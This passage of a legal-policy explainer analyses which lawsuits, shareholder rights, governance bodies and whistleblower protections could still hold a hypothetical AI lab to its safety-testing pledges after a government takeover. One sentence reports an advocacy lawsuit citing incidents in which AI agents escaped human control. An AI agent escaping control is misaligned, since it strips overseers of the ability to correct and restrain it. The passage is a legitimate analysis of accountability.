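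The argument dates from *Yearsley v. W. A. Ross Construction* (1940). A contractor built dikes in the Missouri River on federal instructions, and the work washed away almost 100 acres of a family's farm. The Court held that the contractor was not liable because the government had validly authorised the work and the company had stayed within its instructions.

*Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988) extended the idea to military equipment. A Marine helicopter pilot drowned after a crash, and his father blamed an escape hatch that opened outward, as the government's contract required. The Court said that a supplier is protected if the government approved precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the supplier warned the government about any dangers known to the supplier but not to the government. The last condition gives an AI lab an incentive to skip tests, because the lab has to report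 only the dangers it knows of.

In *GEO Group v. Menocal* (2026), immigration detainees sued a private detention company that had made them clean its facility without pay and paid them $1 a day for other work. The company wanted to appeal before trial, arguing that it shared the government's immunity. The Supreme Court ruled in February that *Yearsley* provides a defence, not immunity. A contractor that loses this argument early on must therefore usually wait until after trial to appeal, which increases the pressure to settle.

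The more important decision is the U.S. Supreme Court's April 2026 ruling in *Hencely v. Fluor Corp*, which arose from a Taliban suicide bombing that killed five people at an American base in Afghanistan. The bomber worked for a military contractor, Fluor, and had built the bomb on the base. The Army found Fluor primarily responsible because it had failed to supervise him as its contract required. Winston Hencely, a soldier who was badly injured when he confronted the bomber, could not sue the government, so he sued Fluor under South Carolina law.

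Lower courts dismissed his case because it arose from combat operations. The Supreme Court revived it by a 6–3 vote. Justice Clarence Thomas wrote that, unless Congress provides otherwise, a contractor ordinarily has a constitutional defence only when someone sues it for doing exactly what the government asked. He cited the 1984 law on nuclear-testing contractors as proof that Congress knows how to give companies more protection when it wants to.

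Thomas also used an example from *Boyle*. If the government orders an air conditioner and specifies only its cooling capacity, the manufacturer must still include the safety features that state law requires. The same reasoning would apply if an order for an AI model did not mention safety tests. *Boyle* also suggests that manufacturers usually get no protection for a standard product, so the example lab would have a weak defence if it sold the government the same model it sold to everyone else.

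Justice Samuel Alito objected in dissent that Hencely's suit could force the military to hand over sensitive documents and let lawyers cross-examine its commanders. The government can still claim the state-secrets privilege, even in a case between private parties. So a lab that loses its contractor defence could still benefit if the government withheld the evidence against it.

### Who could sue the example lab

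The table assumes that the model injures someone in the United States, and that a business customer has a contract requiring the missing tests.

| Form after the takeover | Injured person | Business customer |
|---|---|---|
| Executive agency | Probably loses, unless a federal rule made the tests mandatory | Can recover money, but cannot make the agency run the tests |
| Government corporation | Usually faces the same limits, unless the charter avoids them as the TVA's does | Can probably sue in an ordinary court if the charter allows suits |
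| Government-controlled company | Can sue as before | Can sue as before, but a conservator might be able to cancel the contract |
| Private company with a minority government stake | Can sue as before | Can sue as before |
| Private company under government orders | Can sue, unless officials told the lab to skip the tests | Can sue, unless the order prevented the lab from running the tests |

If an intruder uses the model to empty someone's bank account, the victim would have a weaker case than someone with a physical injury. Many states restrict negligence claims for purely financial losses, regardless of who owns the lab.

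Conservatorship could affect businesses more than injured people. The 2008 law that governs Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac lets their conservator cancel burdensome contracts and pay only direct losses, not lost profits or punitive damages. If Congress gave an AI developer's conservator the same power, the conservator could avoid breaching a promise to test future models by cancelling it first, and the customer would recover little beyond its direct losses.

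## Step 5: Ask what shareholders and directors can still do

An investor can sue over the example lab's missing tests without having used the model. Investors' rights come from owning shares, so a change of ownership affects them more directly than it affects any other lever. A 10% government stake would leave these rights almost intact, whereas a full purchase would end nearly all of them.

### False statements to investors

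Federal securities law bars a company from misleading investors about facts that matter to the value of its shares. To prove fraud, investors must show that the company knowingly or recklessly made a false statement, and that they lost money when the truth came out. They don't normally have to show that they read the statement, because courts presume that the market price reflects public information about the company.

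Boeing's case shows how a safety claim can lead to a securities penalty. After a 737 MAX crashed off Indonesia in October 2018, Boeing assured the public that the aircraft was as safe as any other. According to the U.S. Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the company already knew that a flight-control system posed a safety problem. A second 737 MAX crashed in Ethiopia less than five months after the first. In 2022 Boeing paid $200 million to settle the SEC's case, without admitting wrongdoing.

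The investors' case would depend on the example lab's exact words. "We will test every frontier model" is a promise, and breaking it does not prove that the lab was lying when it made it. Investors would have a much better case if the lab's annual report, published after the untested release, repeated a statement of fact such as "We test every frontier model before release." Courts usually dismiss claims over vaguer language, such as a statement that safety is a priority.

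Companies also protect themselves with warnings. Anthropic's filing for its stock market listing has more than 90 pages of them, including one about existential risks to humanity, according to Law360's *Anthropic's 'Existential Risks' Warning Sets Stage For AI IPOs*. But a warning can mislead if the event it describes has already happened. In 2023, a federal appeals court ruled that investors could sue Facebook because it had described misuse of personal data as a mere possibility when it knew of a real instance. The example lab would run the same risk if it warned that it "may" fail to complete its tests after already skipping them.

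A newly listed company faces a stricter rule, because investors who bought shares in the offering can sue over a false statement in the registration document without proving that the company meant to deceive them. By early December 2026, a few weeks after Anthropic's listing, no investor appeared to have sued over its safety statements. The closest case is Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), which appeared a week before the listing. In it, four advocacy groups accuse Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX of breaking California's unfair-competition law, and cite incidents in which AI agents escaped human control. The groups are not suing as shareholders, and they want a court order rather than money.

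### Directors who ignore safety

Shareholders can bring a derivative suit against directors who fail to oversee the company, though any money they win goes to the company. In the leading case, *In re Caremark* (1996), a Delaware court said that directors must make a good-faith effort to learn whether their company is obeying the law. Directors are liable only if they set up no reporting system, or set one up and then knowingly ignored it. The judge thought this was possibly the hardest claim in corporate law to win.

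*Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) made it somewhat easier for shareholders to sue directors for failing to monitor a major risk. In 2015, contaminated ice cream from Blue Bell Creameries killed three people. The company made almost nothing but ice cream, yet its board had no food safety committee and didn't regularly discuss the subject. The Delaware Supreme Court let the suit proceed because the directors had apparently made no effort to monitor the most important risk in the business. Two years later, a Delaware judge applied the same reasoning to Boeing's board. The directors settled for $237.5 million, which their insurers paid, and Boeing agreed to appoint a director with experience of safety oversight.

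The example lab's board would look much like Blue Bell's if it had never asked about dangerous capabilities. Shareholders would have a harder case if the directors had discussed the tests and decided to skip them, because Delaware courts rarely hold directors liable for taking a business risk that breaks no law. In 2022, for example, a judge dismissed a suit against the directors of the software company SolarWinds over a huge hack, partly because the shareholders could not identify a law the company had broken.

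State AI laws therefore strengthen this lever. Directors may not knowingly let the lab violate California's SB 53 by departing from the lab's published framework, even if doing so is profitable. If a takeover put the lab beyond that law's reach, any remaining shareholders would also lose their best argument.

Two procedural rules also matter after a takeover. Shareholders must normally own their shares from the time of the wrong until the case ends. They must also first ask the board to sue, or show that at least half of the directors could not consider the request impartially.

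### Enforcing a public benefit

The example lab's directors must weigh shareholders' returns against its public purpose and consider the interests of the people it affects. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) gives the company's purpose as developing and maintaining advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit.

In Delaware, only shareholders can sue to enforce this balancing duty, and those suing must together hold a minimum stake. At a private company, the minimum is 2% of the shares. At a listed company, it is 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. If the example lab were worth $500 billion, a 2% stake would cost $10 billion. If the lab were listed, a pension fund could easily meet the $2 million threshold, but most individual investors would have to combine their holdings.

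Winning would be difficult because directors meet their duty if they made an informed and disinterested decision that a person of sound judgement could approve. They could argue that an early release would help hospitals or stop a less careful rival from taking the lead. People outside the company cannot sue under this duty, even if the purpose is to protect them. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* gives this gap as a reason for creating a separate body, because the corporate form allows directors to consider the public but does not make them accountable to it.

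### Anthropic's trust

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust has up to five trustees with no financial interest in the company. It owns one special share that lets it elect and remove a majority of the directors. A company owned by the seven co-founders holds another special share, which carries 50.1% of the votes on most other matters. The public can buy only Class A shares, which together never carry more than 49.9% of the votes, as Lichtenberg (2026) explains in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*.

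This arrangement would make a takeover through the stock market difficult. A government that bought every Class A share would still have only 49.9% of the votes. But if most of the founders could not agree, their votes would be split in the same proportions as the Class A votes. A government with 60% of the Class A shares would then have 60% of the general vote, though the trust would still choose most of the board.

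The trust is a weaker check on an individual release. According to Popular AI (2026) in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*, its trustees have no authority over daily management or strategy. They therefore could not order the company to run a missing test. They could replace directors who refused to order it, but that might take too long. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, describes the trust as more of a good-governance body than an AI safety body, and says the founders and employees together can overrule it.

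Outsiders also know little about who can enforce the trust's terms. The trust agreement was not public as of October, according to the LessWrong post *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026). An earlier critique, *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, cites an account by lawyers that says the company can enforce the agreement, as can groups of shareholders who have held enough stock for long enough. If those terms still apply, a government that owned the whole company could be the only party able to enforce a trust meant to restrain the company.

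The trust would at least have some warning of a sale. The charter that loops describes, which predates the listing, requires Anthropic to notify the trust before transferring a sufficiently capable model or before a majority of its shares changes hands. The trustees could use that time to object, but the notice requirement gives them no veto.

### The OpenAI Foundation and the attorneys general

OpenAI has a stronger arrangement because state officials helped to write it. The company began as a nonprofit and turned its business into a public benefit corporation in October 2025. The original nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, kept about 26% of the shares, and Microsoft held 27%, according to The Next Web's *Musk loses OpenAI lawsuit*. The attorneys general of Delaware and California could have challenged the change, since states supervise charitable assets. They agreed not to, on conditions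 that included these:

- The Foundation appoints the company's directors and can remove them.
- On safety and security questions, the directors may consider only OpenAI's mission, and not shareholders' financial interests.
- The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can require safeguards or halt a release, even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it.
- The committee's chair sits on the Foundation's board but not the company's, and can attend the company's board meetings as an observer.
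- The attorneys general receive advance notice of significant changes to OpenAI's governance.

The committee could stop OpenAI from releasing a model without the promised tests, which none of the lawsuits described above is likely to do. The main weakness is that nearly all of the company's directors also sat on the Foundation's board when the agreement took effect, so the two boards may rarely disagree.

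The conditions would survive a federal minority stake in OpenAI, but they would have little effect if its models and staff moved into a federal agency. The Foundation would then be supervising a company with no models to release, and intergovernmental immunity would stop the states from enforcing the conditions against the agency.

### Musk v. OpenAI

A private challenge to OpenAI's restructuring failed. Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and gave it $38 million in its early years, accused Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, of betraying the charity's purpose. He asked the court to remove both men and dismantle the for-profit company. Michigan Public (2026) reported that OpenAI and Microsoft might also have had to pay the Foundation up to $150 billion. OpenAI's lawyers replied that Musk had given the money without conditions, so he had no charitable trust to enforce.

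On May 18, 2026, after a three-week trial in Oakland, the jury took two hours to find that Musk had sued too late. Its verdict was advisory, but the judge adopted it and dismissed the claims, as AP's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reports. Musk said he would appeal, according to the Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI*.

The verdict did not settle whether OpenAI had broken its promises or whether a donor has the right to sue over a nonprofit lab's conversion. The University of Western Australia's *Elon Musk sued OpenAI and lost* argues that the case shows how hard it is to rely on private individuals to enforce a nonprofit's purpose. Musk was an unusually well-funded claimant, but he owned a rival AI company, which let OpenAI portray his case as an attack on a competitor. An attorney general doesn't need to have donated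 to enforce that purpose, so the states' agreements are probably a more dependable lever than a donor's lawsuit.

### A minority stake

The U.S. government's stake in Intel did not change other shareholders' legal rights, but it affected their voting power. The government bought 433.3 million shares at $20.47 each, about $8.9 billion in total, using grants it had already awarded to Intel but not yet paid. The government has no right to inside information, and it agreed to vote with Intel's board on matters that need shareholder approval, with limited exceptions.

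That promise makes management harder to challenge. Suppose the government held 10% of the example lab on the same terms, and other investors proposed a resolution requiring the missing tests. If the board opposed it and every shareholder voted, supporters would need about 56% of the other investors' votes instead of 50%. By contrast, the board of Senator Sanders's fund would be expected to vote against harmful decisions.

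General Motors provides evidence that investors can still bring securities suits over statements a company made while the government held a large stake. When the company returned to the stock market in November 2010, the Treasury kept about a third of the shares. In 2015 GM agreed to pay $300 million to investors who accused it of hiding defects, including faulty ignition switches that had caused fatal crashes. Their claims covered statements from the first day of the new listing, including three years when the government was a shareholder. However, they did not sue until 2014, after the Treasury had sold all its shares.

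Government orders could weaken a derivative suit more than a government stake would. Directors who obeyed a valid order to skip the tests could say the law left them no choice. They would not have that excuse for telling investors the lab had run the tests, unless the order also required them to keep it secret.

### A majority stake

A government with a majority of the votes can usually choose the board. Other shareholders can still sue on the company's behalf (a derivative suit), and they could argue that directors the government chose cannot decide impartially whether the company should sue over government policy. But if the developer is a Delaware public benefit corporation, the government could remove part of the basis for such suits by voting to drop the company's public purpose. Since 2020, this has required only a simple majority unless the charter sets a higher threshold.

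Suing the government as the controlling shareholder would be much harder. In September 2008 the Federal Reserve Bank of New York rescued the insurer AIG with an $85 billion loan, and the government received 79.9% of the company. Starr International, a large AIG shareholder, sued for tens of billions of dollars. In 2015 the trial judge in *Starr International v. United States* ruled that the Federal Reserve had no legal authority to take the shares. He awarded nothing, because without the loan AIG would have gone bankrupt and its stock would have been worthless.

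In 2017 an appeals court overturned even the finding that the government had acted illegally. It held that the claim belonged to AIG, whose board had decided not to sue, and that Starr could not bring it on its own behalf.

Starr also lost a case in New York. A controlling shareholder of a Delaware company normally has a duty to treat minority shareholders fairly, but in 2014 another appeals court refused to apply that duty to the Federal Reserve Bank of New York because it would have interfered with the bank's federal task of stabilising the economy. A government that bought 60% of the example lab in an emergency would surely rely on the same argument. The argument would be less convincing if the government had bought the shares mainly as an investment.

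### Conservatorship

Shareholders keep their shares under conservatorship, but they lose more of their rights than they would if the government became the majority owner. No current law lets an agency put an AI developer into conservatorship, but Congress could pass one modeled on the 2008 law on Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac.

That law let the Federal Housing Finance Agency exercise the shareholders' powers, and it forbids courts to "restrain or affect" the agency's work as conservator. If Congress used the same wording for AI, a conservator could take over the voting rights attached to the special shares held by Anthropic's trust or the OpenAI Foundation, because both bodies exercise their power over the board as shareholders. A single official would then control the votes that were meant to protect safety from commercial pressure.

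In 2012 the housing agency agreed to give the Treasury nearly all of both companies' future profits, which left private shareholders with no prospect of dividends. In *Perry Capital v. Mnuchin* (2017), the D.C. Circuit held that it could not block the agreement and that shareholders could not bring derivative suits, even though this left the agency to decide whether to sue itself. The court let some claims for breach of contract continue.

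The Supreme Court also read a conservator's powers broadly in *Collins v. Yellen* (2021). Judges can intervene if a conservator exceeds its powers, but the Court found that the agency had not done so. The law allowed it to act in its own interests and those of the public, even at the shareholders' expense. A conservator of the example lab could say that releasing the untested model served the public, and a court would have little room to disagree.

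The surviving contract claims went to trial, and in August 2023 a jury awarded shareholders $612.4 million because the agency had breached its implied duty to deal with them fairly. The verdict compensated them for the fall in their shares' value but did not undo the profit agreement.

Investors misled by a company have their own fraud claims, so those claims do not pass to the conservator. The investors may still have trouble collecting. A 2011 regulation generally stops Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac from paying securities claims during conservatorship unless the agency's director decides payment would serve the conservatorship.

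### Full ownership

If the government buys every share before the untested release, former shareholders could still sue for fraud, but only over what the lab told them while they could buy its stock.

Securities fraud law may also stop applying. The Securities Exchange Act of 1934, which contains the main ban on securities fraud, exempts executive departments, independent establishments of the United States and lending agencies that the government wholly owns. It also exempts their officials when they are doing their jobs. An executive agency running the lab would clearly be exempt. A government corporation would have a weaker claim to exemption, because an AI lab is not a lending agency and might not count as an independent establishment.

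A corporation without shareholders can still have investors. The Tennessee Valley Authority sells bonds to the public, and in 2004 Congress required it to file regular financial reports with the SEC. If a government AI lab borrowed this way, Congress could make it tell bondholders whether it was keeping its safety pledges. But bondholders care mainly about repayment. If they expected the Treasury to cover the lab's debts, a skipped safety test would hardly worry them.

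### Why compensation does not enforce the pledge

The Constitution requires the government to pay just compensation when it takes private property. Courts base that compensation on what the owner lost, not on what the government later does with the property. If the government seized the example lab when it was worth $500 billion, an investor who owned 1% would be entitled to $5 billion whether or not the government ran the promised tests.

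The cost might discourage the government from seizing a lab, but it gives officials no reason to keep the lab's promises afterwards. Shareholders could try to make testing a condition of a voluntary sale. If officials broke it, the sellers could sue for breach of contract, but they would struggle to show that the breach had lost them money, because they would no longer own the company.

### Do shareholders want safety?

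The powers of shareholders and directors may not matter much, because shareholders sue to recover money and may prefer a faster release. If the stock market welcomed the example lab's untested model, the shares would rise and investors would have no loss to sue over. When OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it, investors pressed for his return, and he was back within days.

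Delaware law gives little help to investors who care about wider harm. In *McRitchie v. Zuckerberg* (2024), a Meta shareholder argued that the company's directors should consider the damage its products did to the rest of the economy, and therefore to investors who own shares in many companies. The judge dismissed the case because directors owe their duties to shareholders as investors in that company. Directors of a public benefit corporation have more freedom to consider wider harm, but its shareholders still decide whether to enforce the directors' duty to do so.

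The objection is right that these suits are self-interested, but they can still improve safety. Boeing's shareholders wanted compensation, and their settlement also changed the board. In Musk's case, two former OpenAI directors, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, testified about why they had dismissed Altman. These effects depend on a scandal large enough to attract lawyers, and they usually come after the harm.

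Losing ordinary shareholders might therefore weaken safety less than it first appears, and it would remove some commercial pressure to release models early. Losing a body like OpenAI's safety committee would be more serious, because the committee can block the release of a dangerous model even if there is market demand for it.

### What remains against the example lab

If the government takes a minority stake, shareholders can still bring every suit they could before. The government's votes could make the board harder to replace, particularly if the stake comes with the same terms as its stake in Intel. If the lab instead works under government orders, investors can still sue over false statements, but a valid order to skip the tests would protect the directors from most derivative claims.

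If the government buys a majority, the remaining shareholders can sue over false statements and can probably bring a derivative suit against the directors. If the government votes to remove the lab's public purpose, they could lose the right to enforce it. They would have little chance of holding the government liable. Under a conservatorship like Fannie Mae's, derivative suits and suits over the public purpose lapse. Fraud claims survive, although the conservator might refuse to pay them while it is in charge.

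If a wholly owned government corporation makes the untested release, all the shareholder levers lapse. Bondholders might have a claim if the corporation borrowed from the public and misled them. An executive agency would have no shareholders who could sue its managers and probably no bondholders of its own, and the main securities-fraud law would not apply to it. Its managers would answer to officials and ultimately to the president.

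## Step 6: Ask which whistleblower protections staff keep

Regulators, investors and injured people can act on the example lab's missing tests only if they find out about them, and the lab's staff will know first. Suppose a tester in the lab's California office was responsible for the cyberattack test and knows that nobody ran it. Whistleblower law would limit how the lab could retaliate against her for reporting that, though it would not make the lab run the test. After a takeover, a different statute might protect her, and a skipped test might no longer count as a wrong that she can report.

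### Protection at a private lab

The whistleblower chapter of SB 53, the California law from Step 3, protects employees who are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, according to the AGORA copy. The tester almost certainly qualifies, but a salesperson who overheard her complaining would not. An outside specialist doing the tester's job would not qualify either, because legislators removed contractors from the bill, as the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) notes.

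The tester may report a specific and substantial danger to the public, but only if it comes from a catastrophic risk in SB 53's narrow sense (Step 3). She may also report that the lab has violated SB 53 itself. For example, she may report the lab if she has reasonable cause to believe that it skipped a test promised in its published framework, without having to show that the model could hurt anyone.

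She can take her report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager above her, or a colleague in a similar role who has authority to investigate. SB 53 does not protect her if she goes to a journalist.

If the lab fires an employee after she makes a report, she can sue. A judge can grant temporary relief, which stays in force during an appeal, and can make the lab pay her legal fees if she wins. She must show that her report contributed to the dismissal, and the lab must then prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway. That burden on the lab matters because employers nearly always give another reason. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) describes a senior OpenAI safety executive who lost her job in January 2026, within weeks of objecting to a risky product launch. OpenAI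 said the dismissal had nothing to do with her objections, and she disputes its explanation.

Large developers must also let risk staff report anonymously inside the company and share these reports with officers and directors every quarter. In a suit like those in Step 5, directors who had received a report about the missing tests would find it harder to claim that nobody had told them.

Because the example lab is listed, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 also protects the tester if she reports suspected securities fraud to a federal agency, Congress or a supervisor. If the lab retaliates, she has 180 days to complain to the Labor Department and can win back her job and lost pay. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 adds a reward for people who report to the SEC, worth 10% to 30% of the money collected in cases with penalties above $1 million. A skipped test is not securities fraud, so she would need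 to believe that the lab had misled investors, for example by stating in its annual report that it tests every model.

Sarbanes-Oxley does not cover leaks to the press either. In *Tides v. Boeing* (2011), two Boeing auditors had told a Seattle newspaper about problems with the company's financial controls. A federal appeals court held that Boeing could fire them.

### The federal bills

No federal law specifically protects AI employees who warn of a danger that is not yet illegal. Sayidali and her co-authors point to Daniel Kokotajlo, an OpenAI researcher who in 2024 risked nearly $2 million in vested equity by refusing to sign a lifelong agreement not to criticise the company. OpenAI backed down because of media coverage, not the law.

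Senator Chuck Grassley's AI Whistleblower Protection Act, introduced in May 2025, would fill this gap. It would cover reports of a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security, even if the company had broken no law. According to Legisletter's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, workers who suffered retaliation could get their jobs back with double back pay. The bill was still in committee in June 2026, when Grassley and Senator Chris Coons offered nearly the same text, extended to contractors, as an amendment to the annual defence bill. Neither version appears to have become law by early December.

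Another bipartisan bill would protect people who report wrongdoing at companies under the FTC's jurisdiction, according to *Schakowsky, Trahan, Kean Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Protect FTC Whistleblowers* (Office of Congresswoman Jan Schakowsky, 2026). It would probably do nothing for staff at a federal lab, because the FTC probably has no jurisdiction over one.

### If the tester becomes a federal employee

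In an ordinary civilian agency, the tester would lose SB 53's protections but gain those of the Whistleblower Protection Act of 1989. On paper, the Act is better in several ways. It covers most federal employees, whatever their role. It protects staff who report that officials have broken a law, rule or regulation, badly mismanaged their work, wasted large sums or abused their powers. It also protects staff who warn of a substantial and specific danger to the public, even one far below SB 53's catastrophic threshold.

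She could also talk to the press if no statute specifically forbids the disclosure and no executive order requires the information to be kept secret. In *Department of Homeland Security v. MacLean* (2015), an air marshal had told a reporter that the government planned to take marshals off overnight flights to save money, soon after it had warned of a hijacking threat. His agency fired him because its regulations forbade the disclosure. The Supreme Court ruled for him, holding that an agency's own regulation does not count as a prohibition by law, since otherwise any agency could silence its staff by writing a rule.

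An employee's warning can be protected even if it is wrong, as long as a disinterested observer who knew the same facts could reasonably reach the same conclusion. But the warning must be specific. A decision by the Merit Systems Protection Board (2022) repeats an example from the courts: the law does not protect an environmental official who complains that the agency does too little for the environment, but does protect a nuclear engineer who reports that a reactor's cooling system is inadequate. By that standard, "This lab is careless" would be too vague, while "This model can probably break into hospital networks, and nobody has checked" might be specific enough.

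### The Special Counsel and the Merit Systems Protection Board

A federal employee cannot normally take a retaliation claim straight to court. The tester would first complain to the Office of Special Counsel, which investigates retaliation. If the office closed her case, or 120 days passed, she could appeal to the Merit Systems Protection Board, which can order her agency to reinstate her. The burden of proof would be the same as under SB 53. She could go to a federal appeals court only after the board's decision.

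She could also send her report about the tests to the Special Counsel. If the office found a substantial likelihood that she was right about a danger or a violation, it would have to refer the report to the head of her agency, who would have to investigate and report back. The Special Counsel would then send the findings to the president and Congress. SB 53 has no equivalent process, though this one relies on the agency to investigate itself.

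Both bodies depend on officials whom the president can now probably dismiss at will. In February 2025 President Trump fired the Special Counsel, Hampton Dellinger, and a member of the board, Cathy Harris, although the law allowed him to remove them only for specified reasons such as neglect of duty. Dellinger dropped his lawsuit in March after an appeals court let his dismissal take effect. Trump then named his veterans secretary, and later his trade representative, as acting Special Counsel. The Supreme Court's decision in *Trump v. Slaughter*, described in Step 2, makes it unlikely that a future Special Counsel or board member could block their own removal.

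Without Harris, the three-member Merit Systems Protection Board had only one member left and could not decide appeals from April to October 2025. It had already gone without a quorum from 2017 to 2022 and built up a backlog of about 3,800 cases. The board is working again, and in 2026 two members, Henry Kerner and James Woodruff, signed an order on an employee's removal. But in September 2026 Liz Oyer, a former head of the Justice Department's pardon office, sued over her 2025 dismissal and called the board "a dead end".

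Delay is a serious weakness of whistleblower protections, because a case can continue long after the AI model it concerns is obsolete. Teresa Chambers, the chief of the US Park Police, told the *Washington Post* in 2003 that staff shortages were making parks and roads less safe. She lost her job in 2004 and did not win it back until 2011.

### Jobs and remarks that the act leaves out

The U.S. Code excludes positions of a "confidential, policy-determining, policy-making, or policy-advocating character" from its whistleblower protections. This exception used to affect mainly political appointees. In February 2026 the government's personnel office finalised a rule that would let the president move an estimated 50,000 career jobs into a new policy category. Agencies are supposed to write equivalent protections for staff in these jobs, but each agency would then enforce them against itself. An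 ordinary tester would probably stay outside this category, but the head of testing, who advises on whether to release a model, could easily fall within it.

The president can also exclude other positions if he decides that good administration requires it. In both cases, the exclusion can come after the report, as long as it comes before the punishment. So if the president excluded the tester's job after she reported the missing test, her agency might be able to fire her without violating the act.

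Testers could have particular trouble with a rule for employees whose principal job is to investigate and disclose wrongdoing. When these employees make a disclosure in the normal course of their duties, they must prove that a manager punished them in reprisal for it, a higher standard than other staff face. A tester could argue that she looks for dangerous capabilities in software, not for wrongdoing by officials. But in Government Executive's *New bills would extend whistleblower protections to more feds* (2026), the lawyer Tom Devine warned that a recent board decision had removed normal rights from everyone whose job description lets them act on problems they discover. If Devine is right, the decision could cover most safety staff. Grassley's bill S. 4100 would restore the ordinary standard.

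Agencies may also try to keep staff quiet by contract. Wagner (2026) reported in *Bill would let federal whistleblowers sue if disciplined over violating NDAs* that the administration was considering a drastic expansion of non-disclosure agreements. Such agreements cannot lawfully stop civil servants from reporting a violation or danger to Congress, an inspector general or the Special Counsel. They must also contain a statement preserving whistleblower rights, though a nervous employee might read only the threats.

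### In a government corporation

The act bans retaliation against staff of a government corporation for whistleblowing or refusing an unlawful order, but its rules on non-disclosure agreements do not cover them. Another Grassley bill, S. 4099, would require corporations such as the TVA to tell employees in those agreements that they may still report to Congress, an inspector general or the Special Counsel.

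Staff at a new AI corporation might not get even this much protection. The act takes its definition of a government corporation from another statute, which lists each corporation by name. If Congress created a corporation to run the example lab without adding it to the list, the tester could have trouble showing that the act covered her. The drafters could avoid this by writing whistleblower protection into the corporation's charter.

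### In an intelligence unit

The Whistleblower Protection Act does not cover the National Security Agency, the CIA, the FBI or several other named agencies. The president can also exclude any agency or unit whose principal function is foreign intelligence or counterintelligence. The tester would automatically lose the act's protection if he moved the lab into the National Security Agency. If he put it in the Energy Department, she would keep that protection unless he excluded the lab before the agency punished her, and a lab that mainly sold chatbots would be unlikely to meet the test for exclusion.

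A separate law forbids retaliation against intelligence staff who report similar wrongs, but only if they report to an approved recipient, such as a supervisor, an inspector general or a congressional intelligence committee. The law leaves enforcement to the president. In practice, an employee complains to the agency's inspector general and can ask a panel of other inspectors general to review the result. The panel can only recommend a remedy, and the employee cannot take the case to the Merit Systems Protection Board.

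The route to Congress can also fail. In 2019 an intelligence officer filed a complaint about President Trump's phone call with Ukraine's president. The intelligence inspector general found it credible and urgent, and the law required the acting intelligence director to pass it on to Congress within seven days. He held it back for several weeks because the Justice Department advised that it did not meet the law's definition of an "urgent concern". Congress got it only after a public fight, and a complaint about a skipped software test would attract much less attention.

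### If the lab stays a company

The tester keeps all her current rights if the government takes a minority stake, and broadly keeps them if it buys a majority. With a majority stake, though, the "federal authority" that hears her report under SB 53 might belong to the same government that owns her employer. The securities laws would protect her as long as the company had to file reports with the SEC, but that duty could end if the government bought every share. Under a conservatorship like Fannie Mae's, the limits on state enforcement described in Step 3 could also weaken SB 53.

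The employee would not gain a civil servant's rights in exchange. Caroline Herron, the claimant in the Fannie Mae case from Step 1, was a consultant who said the company had ended her contract because she criticised its handling of a federal mortgage-relief programme. She relied on the constitutional right to free speech and lost, because Fannie Mae was still private.

Staff have extra protections if their lab works for the government under contract. One statute covers contractors of the Pentagon and NASA, and another covers most other federal contractors. Both protect employees who report a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, or a violation of law related to the contract. The tester could report to Congress, an inspector general, a contract official or a responsible manager at the lab. An inspector general would investigate any retaliation, and if the agency refused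 to help or took more than 210 days, she could sue the lab before a jury, which a civil servant has no right to do. But the process starts with an inspector general, and Trump has fired 19 of them, according to Government Executive.

The contractor statutes have two gaps that matter after a takeover. They do not cover work for intelligence agencies, where a weaker law, similar to the one for intelligence employees, protects contractors' staff. They also let a contractor punish a whistleblower if a federal official with the authority to do so orders the reprisal and leaves the contractor no choice. The bill S. 4631 would close both gaps. Under the version the Senate passed in May 2026, reproduced by congress.wiki (2026), no executive official has the authority to request such a reprisal.

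The House debated the bill on November 30. Bureaucracy Times' *Two New Senators, a Permitting Rule, and a Whistleblower Bill* (2026) reports that the bill won a voice vote, but that the House postponed the decision after a member objected that too few colleagues were present. Newsroom America's *House Returns Week of November 30 With Whistleblower, Transplant and Affordability Bills* (2026) reports that the House was considering an amended text. The Senate would therefore have to approve the bill again before this Congress ends in early January.

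Government work could also give the tester a new legal option. If a federal contract required the cyberattack test and the lab falsely certified that it had run it, she could sue on the government's behalf under the False Claims Act and keep up to 30% of the money recovered. This route has been less secure since a Florida judge ruled such private suits unconstitutional in 2024. It would also be of little use if officials had agreed to skip the test, because the lab could say that it had deceived nobody.

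### Security clearances and classified facts

A tester working for the government who studies whether a model can help make weapons or attack computer networks would probably need a security clearance. She could not do the job without one, so an agency that wanted to remove her could start by revoking her clearance.

Courts will hardly review a decision to deny or revoke a security clearance. In *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988), a worker at a submarine base in Washington State lost his job because the Navy denied him a clearance over his criminal record and past drinking. The Supreme Court held that the Merit Systems Protection Board could check whether the Navy had followed its procedures, but not whether the denial was right. Later rulings applied this limit to whistleblower cases. An agency that fires a whistleblower on a false pretext must defend its stated reason, but an agency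 that revokes her clearance by calling her a security risk usually does not have to.

Since 2014, a statute has forbidden agencies to retaliate against whistleblowers through their security clearances. An employee can appeal inside the agency and then to a panel of inspectors general, but the statute gives her no right to challenge the merits of the decision in court.

The government could also classify the test results (see Step 7). The tester could then no longer take them to a newspaper without risking prosecution under the Espionage Act, which has no public-interest exception. She could still take them to the Special Counsel or an inspector general. The Whistleblower Protection Act also protects her if she gives them to Congress, unless an intelligence agency classified them or they reveal intelligence sources and methods.

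### The free speech that public employees gain and lose

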